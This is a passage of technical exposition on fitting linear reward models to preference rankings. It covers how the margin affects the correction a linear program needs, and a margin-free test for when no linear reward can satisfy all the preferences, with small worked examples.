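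On the deliberation data, the margin was 0.00001, so ignoring the features on all 500 questions would take a total correction of at most 0.02. The program without the extra penalty needed 0.0126 with 150 features, 0.0079 with 500 and 0.0021 with 768. At 768 features, the linear part produced most of the ordering, but only at this small margin. A gap of 0.00001 counts as the right order but has almost no effect on reinforcement learning.

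The total can be positive even when a linear reward would work, if the margin is too large. In the six-response example with ε = 0.01, the weights (1, 1) reproduce the majority ranking, but no weights between −1 and 1 can make every gap larger than 0.01. With a margin of 1, the program would add corrections that are unnecessary to reproduce the ranking.

Nasipuri and colleagues give a test that doesn't depend on the margin. For each required preference, subtract the features of the other response from those of the preferred one. A linear reward can satisfy all the preferences unless nonnegative multiples of these difference vectors, not all zero, add up to zero. In the four-response example, the feature difference is 1 for e over f and −62 for f over g, so 62 times the first plus the second is zero. No linear reward can satisfy both preferences, because both score gaps would have to be positive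 while 62 times the first plus the second equaled zero.
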